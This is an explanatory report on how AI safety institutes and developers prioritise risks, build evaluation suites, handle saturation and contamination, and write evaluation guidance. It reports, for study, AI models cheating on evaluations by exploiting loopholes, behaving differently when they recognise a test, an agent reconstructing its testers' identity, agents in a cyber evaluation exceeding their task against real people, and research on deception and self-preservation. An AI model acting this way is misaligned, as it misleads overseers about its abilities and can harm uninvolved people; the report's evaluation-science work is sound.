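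An earlier draft gave everyday harms even less weight, moving discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported. The digital-rights group CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters were counting only risks that arose strictly from advanced capabilities, although the AI Act recognises bias and privacy as concerns. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that they had never intended to make assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary. The final Code improves on the draft by obliging companies to consider such risks, but it still requires that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities.

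In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs explain that they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 providers because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of the most advanced capabilities. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it makes the Code a poor guide to which harms matter most overall.

Putting a risk on a compulsory list doesn't produce a test for it. OpenAI's governance framework covers all four of the Code's risks but has no worked-out risk levels for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

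### Hazards chosen by consensus

MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members come from companies and universities, had to choose targets for a public benchmark for chatbot safety. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how its working group reviewed more than 25 existing lists of hazards and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. The group chose 13 categories of harm, each of which had to be internationally recognised as illegal or pose especially high risks to society or to individuals.

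The first version tested seven of the categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The working group left specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content for later. The criteria don't explain this division. The group had used election misinformation to illustrate risks to society and the disclosure of private information to illustrate risks to individuals, yet it postponed both. Some of the postponed categories are harder to judge from a reply alone. To recognise defamation, for example, a grader has to know whether a damaging claim is true.

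Practical considerations also limited the tests. MLCommons started with text chatbots, which it called a "tractable starting point", and used single prompts because conversations are much harder to assess. It left specialist terms out so that it could publish the prompts, and acknowledged that this made the prompts less effective. A model may refuse to explain how to "make a bomb" but answer a chemist's narrower question, so a good result on weapons was weak evidence of safety against a knowledgeable attacker.

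The next version, described in *AILuminate* (2025), covered 12 hazards. It added the postponed categories, with election advice now part of specialised advice. The working group chose the hazards by consensus and wanted a minimum standard for all regions. Anyone could join the group, though most members were researchers and engineers. Developers could switch off the tests for sexual content and specialised advice if these were not a problem for their product.

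The group left out bias, which it called a challenging hazard. A separate team was working on a narrower test that compares replies to pairs of prompts, such as one suggesting that ballet is for girls and one suggesting that it is for boys. A program scores how positive each reply is, and the team uses the difference as a measure of stereotyping. To keep the work manageable, the team covered only stereotypes about men and women from English-speaking parts of the United States. This is a sensible first experiment, but an employer in Nairobi could learn very little from a good result about whether the model treats applicants fairly.

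China started later, with a broader list. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help build a national benchmark. It would cover 31 risks across content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated stress tests and human reviewers would look for hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard platform to support compliance. The need for compliance helps explain the attention to everyday faults, since a company selling a chatbot has to worry about leaked customer records whether or not the chatbot could help with a weapon.

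### What each body put first

| Body | First targets | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2024 | Misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems, safeguards | Significant, plausible risks for which it had or could get the skills |
| MLCommons, 2024 | Seven hazards, including crimes, weapons, self-harm and hate | Recognised crimes or especially high risks, within what it could test and publish |
| International Network, 2024 | Mathematics, reading, knowledge in several languages | Practice in joint testing |
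| NIST's ARIA pilot, 2024 | Television spoilers, meal plans, travel advice | Safe, reusable stand-ins for other risks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | All five conditions met |
| EU Code, 2025 | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models |
| CAISI, 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign influence through adversaries' AI | "Demonstrable" risks to national security |
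| China's planned benchmark, 2026 | Six areas, including fairness, privacy and trustworthiness | A standard platform for industrial compliance |

Much of the disagreement arose because each body wanted to use the results differently. A company deciding whether to hold back a model has good reason to test for catastrophic abilities, while a standard for ordinary chatbots should cover everyday failures. So none of these lists works as a general ranking of the dangers of AI.

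### When measurability is a minimum requirement

Suppose an institute has the resources for one new test and has three candidates. Its staff score each from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility and measurability.

| Candidate | Severity | Plausibility | Measurability | All three multiplied | Severity × plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 | 15 |
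| Slow manipulation of voters | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

If the staff multiply all three scores, medical advice ranks first with 50 points, but only because it is so easy to measure. If they instead require a measurability score of at least 3 and rank the remaining candidates by severity times plausibility, the cyberattack ranks first, with 15 points to medical advice's 10.

Setting a minimum score for measurability is usually better than multiplying it by severity. Once a test is good enough to inform a decision, making it easier to run doesn't make the harm any worse. Multiplying would make sense if the measurability score were the probability of detecting a real danger, because a test that misses half the dangerous models prevents less harm, but a rough score from 1 to 5 is not a probability. Severity scores aren't proportional to harm either. An attack on a power grid could be thousands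 of times worse than one piece of bad advice, yet it scores only two and a half times as high.

Requiring a minimum measurability score also has a drawback, because it excludes voter manipulation, which has the highest combined score for severity and plausibility. If the risks were ranked on those two scores alone, manipulation would come first and medical advice last, the reverse of the order produced by multiplying all three scores. An institute that uses a minimum therefore needs a separate category for risks that fail it, like OpenAI's research categories, and some money to develop better tests for them. It should also check how easily the ranking changes, since raising the severity of medical advice from 2 to 3 would tie it with the cyberattack.

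### How much testing a risk needs

Ranking risks doesn't settle how much testing each one should get. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) address this question for European regulators in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They assume that a regulator has already identified a risk and ask how much testing the regulator can reasonably require. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

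A suitable test gives at least a minimum amount of useful information, much like the measurability minimum in the example. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, relate closely to the risk and follow sound measurement practice. Tests that are saturated, or so hard that every model scores near zero, are poor at detecting changes in performance.

A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. The burden includes staff time, computing costs and intrusion into the company's business. The regulator weighs this burden against the value of the information, considering how risky the model seems and how large the company is. A burdensome test may be reasonable for a widely used model that shows signs of danger but excessive for a small company's harmless model.

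Mougan and colleagues describe three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. BountyBench more closely matches the conditions security experts work in, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws, realistically and from start to finish, and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require the cheapest test first and the others only if the results were worrying or unclear.

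Testing in stages could save a lot of work. Suppose the three tests take 1, 10 and 40 days of work, and a regulator wants results for ten models. Giving all ten the longest test would take 400 days. If all ten take the shortest test, three go on to the middle one and one of those takes the longest, the total is 10 + 30 + 40 = 80 days. The other 320 days could go towards risks that nobody is testing.

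As with UK AISI's tiers, this works only if the screening test does not miss dangerous models. HonestCyberEval offers some protection against such misses because its task is easier than the real one. A model that can't exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided.

The three-part proposal is less exact than it looks. Mougan and colleagues concede that comparing the value of different tests takes several measures and some judgement about what matters, and that researchers still have to work out the minimum requirements for a suitable test. They also want evaluators to keep testing until they are confident enough in the risk estimate, which could cancel much of the saving for the most capable models.

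### Whether evaluators measure what is easy

Critics suspect that evaluators choose their targets largely for convenience. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarks tend to reflect the priorities and circumstances of the people who make them. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. A researcher can produce such a dataset unintentionally, through reasonable decisions such as writing questions about familiar subjects and using sources that are easy to find.

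AILuminate's test of medical, legal and financial advice is a clear example of a target chosen for convenience. A chatbot may give such advice if it warns that the advice may be unreliable and recommends a professional. Graders can check for a warning much more easily than they can check a diagnosis. But a chatbot could pass this category after recommending the wrong dose of a drug, as long as it added the warning, while one that gave the right dose without a warning would fail.

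The objection is weaker as an explanation of which risks governments and developers chose, because they chose some that are hard to test. Biological weapons are among the hardest subjects to test. Los Alamos supervised ten people in a laboratory for days and got an inconclusive result. The EU Code requires companies to assess loss of control and manipulation, even though OpenAI is still working out how to assess manipulation.

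Once evaluators have chosen a risk, convenience has more influence on which tasks they use. The US institute, for example, tested for biological danger with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can defend this as a first step if they state what the questions leave out. Even a crude test can sometimes lower the estimate of risk, because a model that fails easy biology questions probably can't guide a novice through harder work. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they call many benchmarks "largely useless" for lack of evidence that the benchmarks measure the right thing.

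### The narrower focus of the UK and US institutes

In February 2025, the UK government renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute had already tested career advice for bias, but the government told Parliament that others were dealing with bias. That June, CAISI turned to "demonstrable risks" to national security, a change accompanied by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaints about censorship and regulation. Convenience doesn't explain this change of direction, because bias was one of the easier subjects to test.

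There is a good argument for a government institute to specialise when skilled staff are scarce, because it does the most good where nobody else can do the work. A university can test a chatbot for stereotypes, but it can't ask intelligence officers whether a simulated attack is realistic. An attack with a biological weapon would also be severe enough to justify extensive testing even if it is unlikely.

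The career-advice test showed a difference between teenagers with richer and poorer parents more clearly than any published test had shown that a model could help a novice build a weapon. So the word "demonstrable" does not by itself favour national security. An institute may reasonably put weapons first because they could kill more people, but then it is choosing by severity rather than by how clearly a harm has been demonstrated.

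Security work pushed out some of the work on everyday harms, most clearly the work on bias. Little changed in practice at the US institute, because its published 2024 tests had not covered bias, and ARIA continued to study everyday uses elsewhere in NIST. The UK institute also kept some of its work on society. Its staff contributed to the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, and its 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers how chatbots talk to people in sensitive situations.

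Whether that loss matters depends on whether others do the work. Companies, charities and broadcasters all publish tests of factual accuracy, but bias is less well covered. Developers often report only BBQ, AILuminate did not cover bias, and a company following the EU Code can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk. Outside researchers can test a model once it is public, but unlike the UK institute, they usually can't examine it before release. Adding a few bias tests to an evaluation the institute was already running would have cost little compared with a laboratory study.

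## How long a first suite stays useful

A test can address the right risk and still become useless within a year. Models may reach the top of its scale, learn its answers during training, or recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. By 2026 evaluators had encountered all of these problems, sometimes with tests they had just finished building.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

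ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks, launched the test in March 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the best frontier model at the time scored 0.50%.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
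|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores are ARC Prize's, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the columns differ. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Running GPT-6 Astra cost $19,000 in the adapted setup and $26,000 in the standard one.

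The choice of setup changes GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points, enough to determine whether the test is saturated or still useful for telling models apart. A test for a dangerous ability should use the higher score, while a comparison of two companies' models needs equal conditions. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, saw "a potential parity issue" in letting companies use different settings but accepted the practice as long as they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

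Some setups help the model too much. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game with a hand-built setup and 0% in an unfamiliar game. The adapted setup manages the model's memory but doesn't supply a strategy for a particular game, so Astra's result is better evidence of general ability.

### UK AISI's hardest cyber test

UK AISI's cyber tests lost their usefulness about as quickly. Before April 2025 no model could complete its expert-level hacking challenges. A year later, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. These challenges test skills separately, so the institute had also built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other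 range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts took five months to build it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

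Models have therefore either failed every attempt at Zero Energy or succeeded every time. A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 76%, so testers can't tell from this result whether the newer Astra is better than the older one. They can still compare time and cost. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can break into every company.

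The instructions for running a test can also go out of date. In the International Network's third exercise, doubling the token limit hardly changed the scores. But UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising compute limits changed both the ability it measured and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. By April it allowed up to 50 million tokens on its harder hacking challenges, 20 times the earlier limit.

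### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real open-source software. Each task includes a description of the problem and hidden tests that the fix must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 older tasks in 2024 and that the company kept 500. The benchmark became a standard figure in model announcements. Then the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

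OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a function named get_annotation. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

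OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so if no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The leading model was already within three points of that.

Some models already knew some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini did so from a task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check for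 leaks and read the strongest examples by hand. The audit does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

Contamination and faulty tests are worse together. When a hidden test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, a model that has seen the answer can pass, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it fails. The benchmark then measures memory on the tasks that still separate the leading models.

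In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. A model that failed every broken task could have scored at most about 70%, so the leading model must have passed roughly a third of them or more. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

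### When a model recognises a test

When models recognise that they are being tested, the results most distorted are those from tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent leaks private data. Suppose an agent leaks data in 2% of runs when it recognises a test and in 10% when it does not. If it recognises half the tests, evaluators will measure a leak rate of 6%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of them, they will measure 2.8% and may think the new model is safer, even though both leak data 10% of the time in real use.

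The simplest way to detect whether a model recognises a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. While working on the edit_only task, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Counting such remarks gives an uncertain estimate of how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. The remark also need not mean that the task seemed artificial, since programmers expect their code to be tested in ordinary work too.

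Measuring how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour takes an experiment, such as running the same task with and without the details that give the test away and comparing what the model does. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't would give weaker evidence, because the tasks that look most artificial may also differ in other ways.

In April 2026 UK AISI examined how much an agent could find out about its surroundings by putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on the institute's research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent looking for clues could find them, but not how often agents notice such clues during a normal test or what they do differently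 afterwards.

That July, UK AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, because the model gets credit for a skill it didn't use.

### The evidence on loss of control

Artificial tests are a particular problem in research on loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Their rubric, adapted from Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), covers construct validity, content validity (whether a test covers the full scope of the property) and external validity (whether the finding would hold in real use). Three of them separately rated each study against a fixed list of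 questions, and the majority decided whether each kind of validity was reasonable, called for caution or was insufficient.

None of the 19 studies met the standard for a firm finding that a model had one of the properties. One met it for a negative finding, with evidence against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. None had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, not that the risk is unlikely. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results and makes the shortage of firm evidence more notable.

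The rubric is strict, because a single rating of "insufficient" makes a study's finding speculative. This is sensible for a regulator who needs to know how firmly to rely on a result, but an artificial experiment can still usefully show that a behaviour is possible. The verdict on situational awareness was "weakly implausible" overall, but stricter marking would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous marking could have made it "weakly plausible". The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so even the firmest result may no longer hold for current ones.

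### What the remedies cost

Keeping questions private is the obvious protection against contamination. ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it comes from a hidden test set. For GDPval, OpenAI has professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the answers. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources. Privacy also hides a test's faults, as it does with classified tests, so somebody outside the team that wrote the test needs to be allowed to inspect it.

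People who publish a test can put it behind a password or add canary strings, which are distinctive text that helps AI companies find the test in their training data and remove it. Canary strings only help if the companies look for them.

New questions can help with both contamination and saturation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Running a model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public would help to settle this, since a similar gap would suggest that the newer flaws are harder. Evaluators also need to run several models on both versions whenever they change the questions, to keep scores comparable over time.

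UK AISI prepared harder tasks in advance, but Zero Energy shows how far beyond current models such tasks need to be. UK AISI cites results implying that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(5/4.2), or about 2.3, during five months of building. A test meant to last another year would need tasks about 16 times as long as those models could complete when building began, for example 50 hours instead of three. Cyber ranges may not follow the software trend, though UK AISI found that task length in its own narrow cyber suite was also doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded the trend. Very hard tasks also reveal little about weaker models, which all score zero unless testers give credit for partial progress, as they can on a range with 32 steps.

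Realistic settings improve external validity and give a model fewer clues that it is in a test, but they can be dangerous. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. The institute disclosed this in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test design before resuming most of its work around the end of September. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity when testing for the most dangerous properties.

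Even a new and realistic test can be run too late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge during development. A suite designed for the weeks before a public release, as the institute's first one was, misses the period when a company's staff are already using the model. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before internal use and could block that use if the results were bad.

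### Fixing the test or the way people make tests

UK AISI wants its October guidance to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements on developers. So someone will eventually have to decide what those standards should specify.

If a standard names a particular test, every developer takes it under the same conditions, and none can pick the benchmark on which its model scores best. But a regulator who had adopted SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI released it in August 2024 would have been enforcing a test that OpenAI itself abandoned 18 months later. If the regulator had then switched to the replacement OpenAI recommended, that test would have failed too.

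A standard could instead specify how people make and run tests, including how many experts check each question, how they look for contamination, how much compute a model may use and which results mean the test should be retired. ARC Prize already publishes a policy on how it chooses systems, tests them and reports the results. But two institutes could follow the same procedure and produce tests of very different difficulty, and a developer could then choose the easier one.

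A standard could avoid most of this by keeping the procedure fixed and specifying each test only for a limited time. One body would issue each edition of the test, every developer would test its models on it, and the body would run some older models on both the outgoing and incoming editions to link the scores. NHTSA's crash test with a newer dummy served much the same purpose. For AI, the body should use scores and audits to decide when an edition ends, because an annual timetable would have been too slow for ARC-AGI-3.

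## Written guidance for evaluators and the US audit commitments of 2026

By December 2026, institutes and developers had written down much of what they had learned, so evaluators no longer had to work everything out for themselves. A newcomer would probably get the most practical help from *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members of this government network completed the document in July, but it sets no pass marks. Six US companies had also promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, before anyone had agreed on what an audit should check.

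### How practice became text

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* was an early attempt at guidance. The Forum interviewed safety experts at its member companies and made six recommendations, while admitting that there was little scientific consensus to draw on. For example, evaluators should vary their prompts, because a model may answer differently when asked about an "explosive device" than about "homemade fireworks". They should also usually measure how much dangerous information a model supplies beyond what a web search would find. The advice is sound but too general to follow step by step, since it doesn't specify how many prompts to use or how to combine the results.

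The EU's 2025 Code of Practice requires the companies that follow it to run model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Internal validity means that the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test, such as a wrong answer key. External validity means that the results hold in real use. A test is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get the same result. A test can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, Singapore's first run of GSM8K misread correct answers, but repeating it would probably have given the same wrong score.

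The Code is vaguer about what evaluators need from developers. It calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They also report that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

The International Network took longer to agree on a text. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name and turned to the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026, UK AISI summarised what members had and had not agreed on. The July guidance also relies heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a more detailed guide from the US measurement agency, and links to a version that was still an initial public draft.

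### The Network's procedure

The procedure covers automated tests, meaning those graded by a program or another model, and is for evaluators who use existing tests. Suppose a pharmacy chain hires a small testing firm to find out whether a model can tell customers which medicines are safe to take together.

The firm first decides why it is testing. To choose between two models, the chain needs a fair comparison, but to find out whether either is good enough, it needs a baseline, such as pharmacists' answers to the same questions. The purpose also determines which mistakes matter most. In the Network's example, one employer may want a hiring tool that misses few strong candidates, while another wants one that lets few weak candidates through. The pharmacy would presumably prefer a needless warning to a missed danger.

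Next, the firm defines the construct, including what it leaves out. It might test whether the model recognises dangerous pairs of common medicines and leave doses for another test. Then it reviews public benchmarks, reading some of their questions. It checks what each benchmark measures, whether leading models have saturated it, whether it has enough questions, and whether they may have been in the models' training data.

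The firm then writes a protocol that specifies the questions, the prompts and the scoring. The scoring must be the same for every model. The prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. If a model grades the answers, the firm should compare a sample of its grades with human ones. The International Network also warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score easily.

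For the next step, elicitation, the Network recommends dividing the test's questions into three separate sets. Perhaps two to five questions are for experimenting by hand, about 70–80% are for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% are for the final score. The Network considers tuning and scoring on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Saving only 100 questions for the final score makes that score less precise. If the model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, compared with about four if all 400 questions counted. Cybench has only 40 hacking challenges, so the same split would leave 8 to 12 for the score. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that a large test doesn't need such a large tuning set. For a small test, the firm could tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and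 keep all of the test's own tasks for scoring.

The firm begins with small runs to catch bugs, keeps complete logs, and records the model version, the settings and the company that served the model. The company matters because the same model can have materially different abilities when served by different companies, for example if one has compressed it. The firm then reads transcripts, especially those of failures. It may find that the model looked up the answers online, refused to answer or misunderstood the instructions.

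To detect a badly served model, the Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is sensible, but if the firm looks for bugs whenever its score is lower than the developer's and stops when the two agree, it will tend to end up with the developer's number. It should check just as carefully when the scores match.

Some of this advice closely resembles lessons from the first suites. For example, the Network's glossary lists preregistration as best practice, and UK AISI had already begun writing its plans and draft reports in advance in 2024.

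### What the guidance leaves out

The Network deliberately kept the scope narrow. Most of the subjects it left out were central to the first suites.

| Left out | Example from an early suite | What a new evaluator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Building new tests | UK AISI's private hacking challenges | How hard to make the tasks, and who should check them |
| Interpreting results | A score of 60% on microbiology questions | Whether the score should change a decision |
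| Agents | Cybench | Which tools, scaffold and limits to use |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | How much effort a real attacker would make |
| Propensities, or what a model tends to do | The trading agent that used an insider tip | How often it would happen in real use |
| Uplift studies | Los Alamos's study of ten people | Whom to recruit and what task to give them |

The guidance fully covers only one of the four techniques in UK AISI's first suite, automated questions, and it assumes that somebody else has written the questions. It refers readers to other documents on agents and uplift studies, though it says much of its advice also applies to agents.

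The guidance doesn't explain how to build tests, which is a serious gap for anyone assembling a first suite. An evaluator who relies on existing public tests inherits their omissions. Caban noted, for example, that they lack questions about evading human oversight, so a firm could follow every step of the guidance and still have no test of that risk.

Leaving out interpretation matters even more, because somebody has to act on the result. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares evaluations to laboratory experiments and recommends asking what the researchers measured and what claims those measurements support. A biologist might show that treated cells contain less of a protein and conclude that the treatment suppresses its production, but the cells could also be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a model that fails a set of hacking challenges may lack the skill,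 or the evaluator may have given it poor tools. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, notes that a score of 90% might be excellent or merely good.

The narrow scope is defensible because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and ten governments can agree more easily on how to keep logs than on which results are dangerous. UK AISI reports that the Network will pay particular attention to agents next. In the meantime, companies may mostly commission the tests that have official guidance, although the Network recommends combining them with other kinds of test.

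### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice differs

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers agents and safeguards. OpenAI wants every report to state what claim the test was designed to support, because the claim determines the right setup. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible combination of tools, prompts and budget. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount.

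OpenAI gives good evidence that the test setup affects scores. In UK AISI's cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the limit. OpenAI concludes that a score measured under a limited budget is only a lower bound on ability. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and one in 20 succeeds, an attacker would pay about $1,000 per success on average, which many attackers could afford despite the low success rate.

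Cheating, by contrast, can inflate results. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a loophole, the estimate fell to about six hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose such corrections so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

OpenAI and the International Network both want evaluators to decide the purpose first, to keep scoring the same when comparing models, and to look for contamination, refusals, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test. The Network also asks evaluators to report margins of error, which OpenAI's reporting list omits, and to tune on separate questions, which OpenAI doesn't tell them to do. An evaluator who followed only OpenAI's list could describe the setup thoroughly and still leave readers unable to tell whether a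 five-point lead was due to chance.

OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and it suggests Codex's open-source version as a shared setup for comparing coding agents. Codex is a reasonable choice for measuring what an OpenAI model can do, because customers use it. In a comparison with Claude or Gemini, Codex could favour OpenAI's models, which may have had more training with it. OpenAI's alternative, a fixed set of several setups chosen in advance, would be fairer.

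Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation differently, as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not of its capabilities. Propensity is one of the subjects the Network left out, and OpenAI had also set it aside, in a footnote saying that more work was needed. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests somebody built.

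The difference in definition can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose a user asks for the right dose of a painkiller and the model refuses to answer. In a test of medical knowledge, the refusal hides what the model knows, so the evaluator may adjust the prompt to avoid it. In a safety evaluation of Anthropic's kind, the refusal is the result, and the evaluator has to judge whether it made harm less likely or more likely, as it could if the user then guessed the dose. Strong elicitation suits the first test, while the second usually needs prompts that ordinary users would write.

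Anthropic's advice on grading is close to the Network's. In separate criteria for wellbeing research grants, Anthropic asks applicants to compare automated graders with human experts, report how well the two agree, and read some transcripts by hand. It also suggests grading with a different model from the ones being tested.

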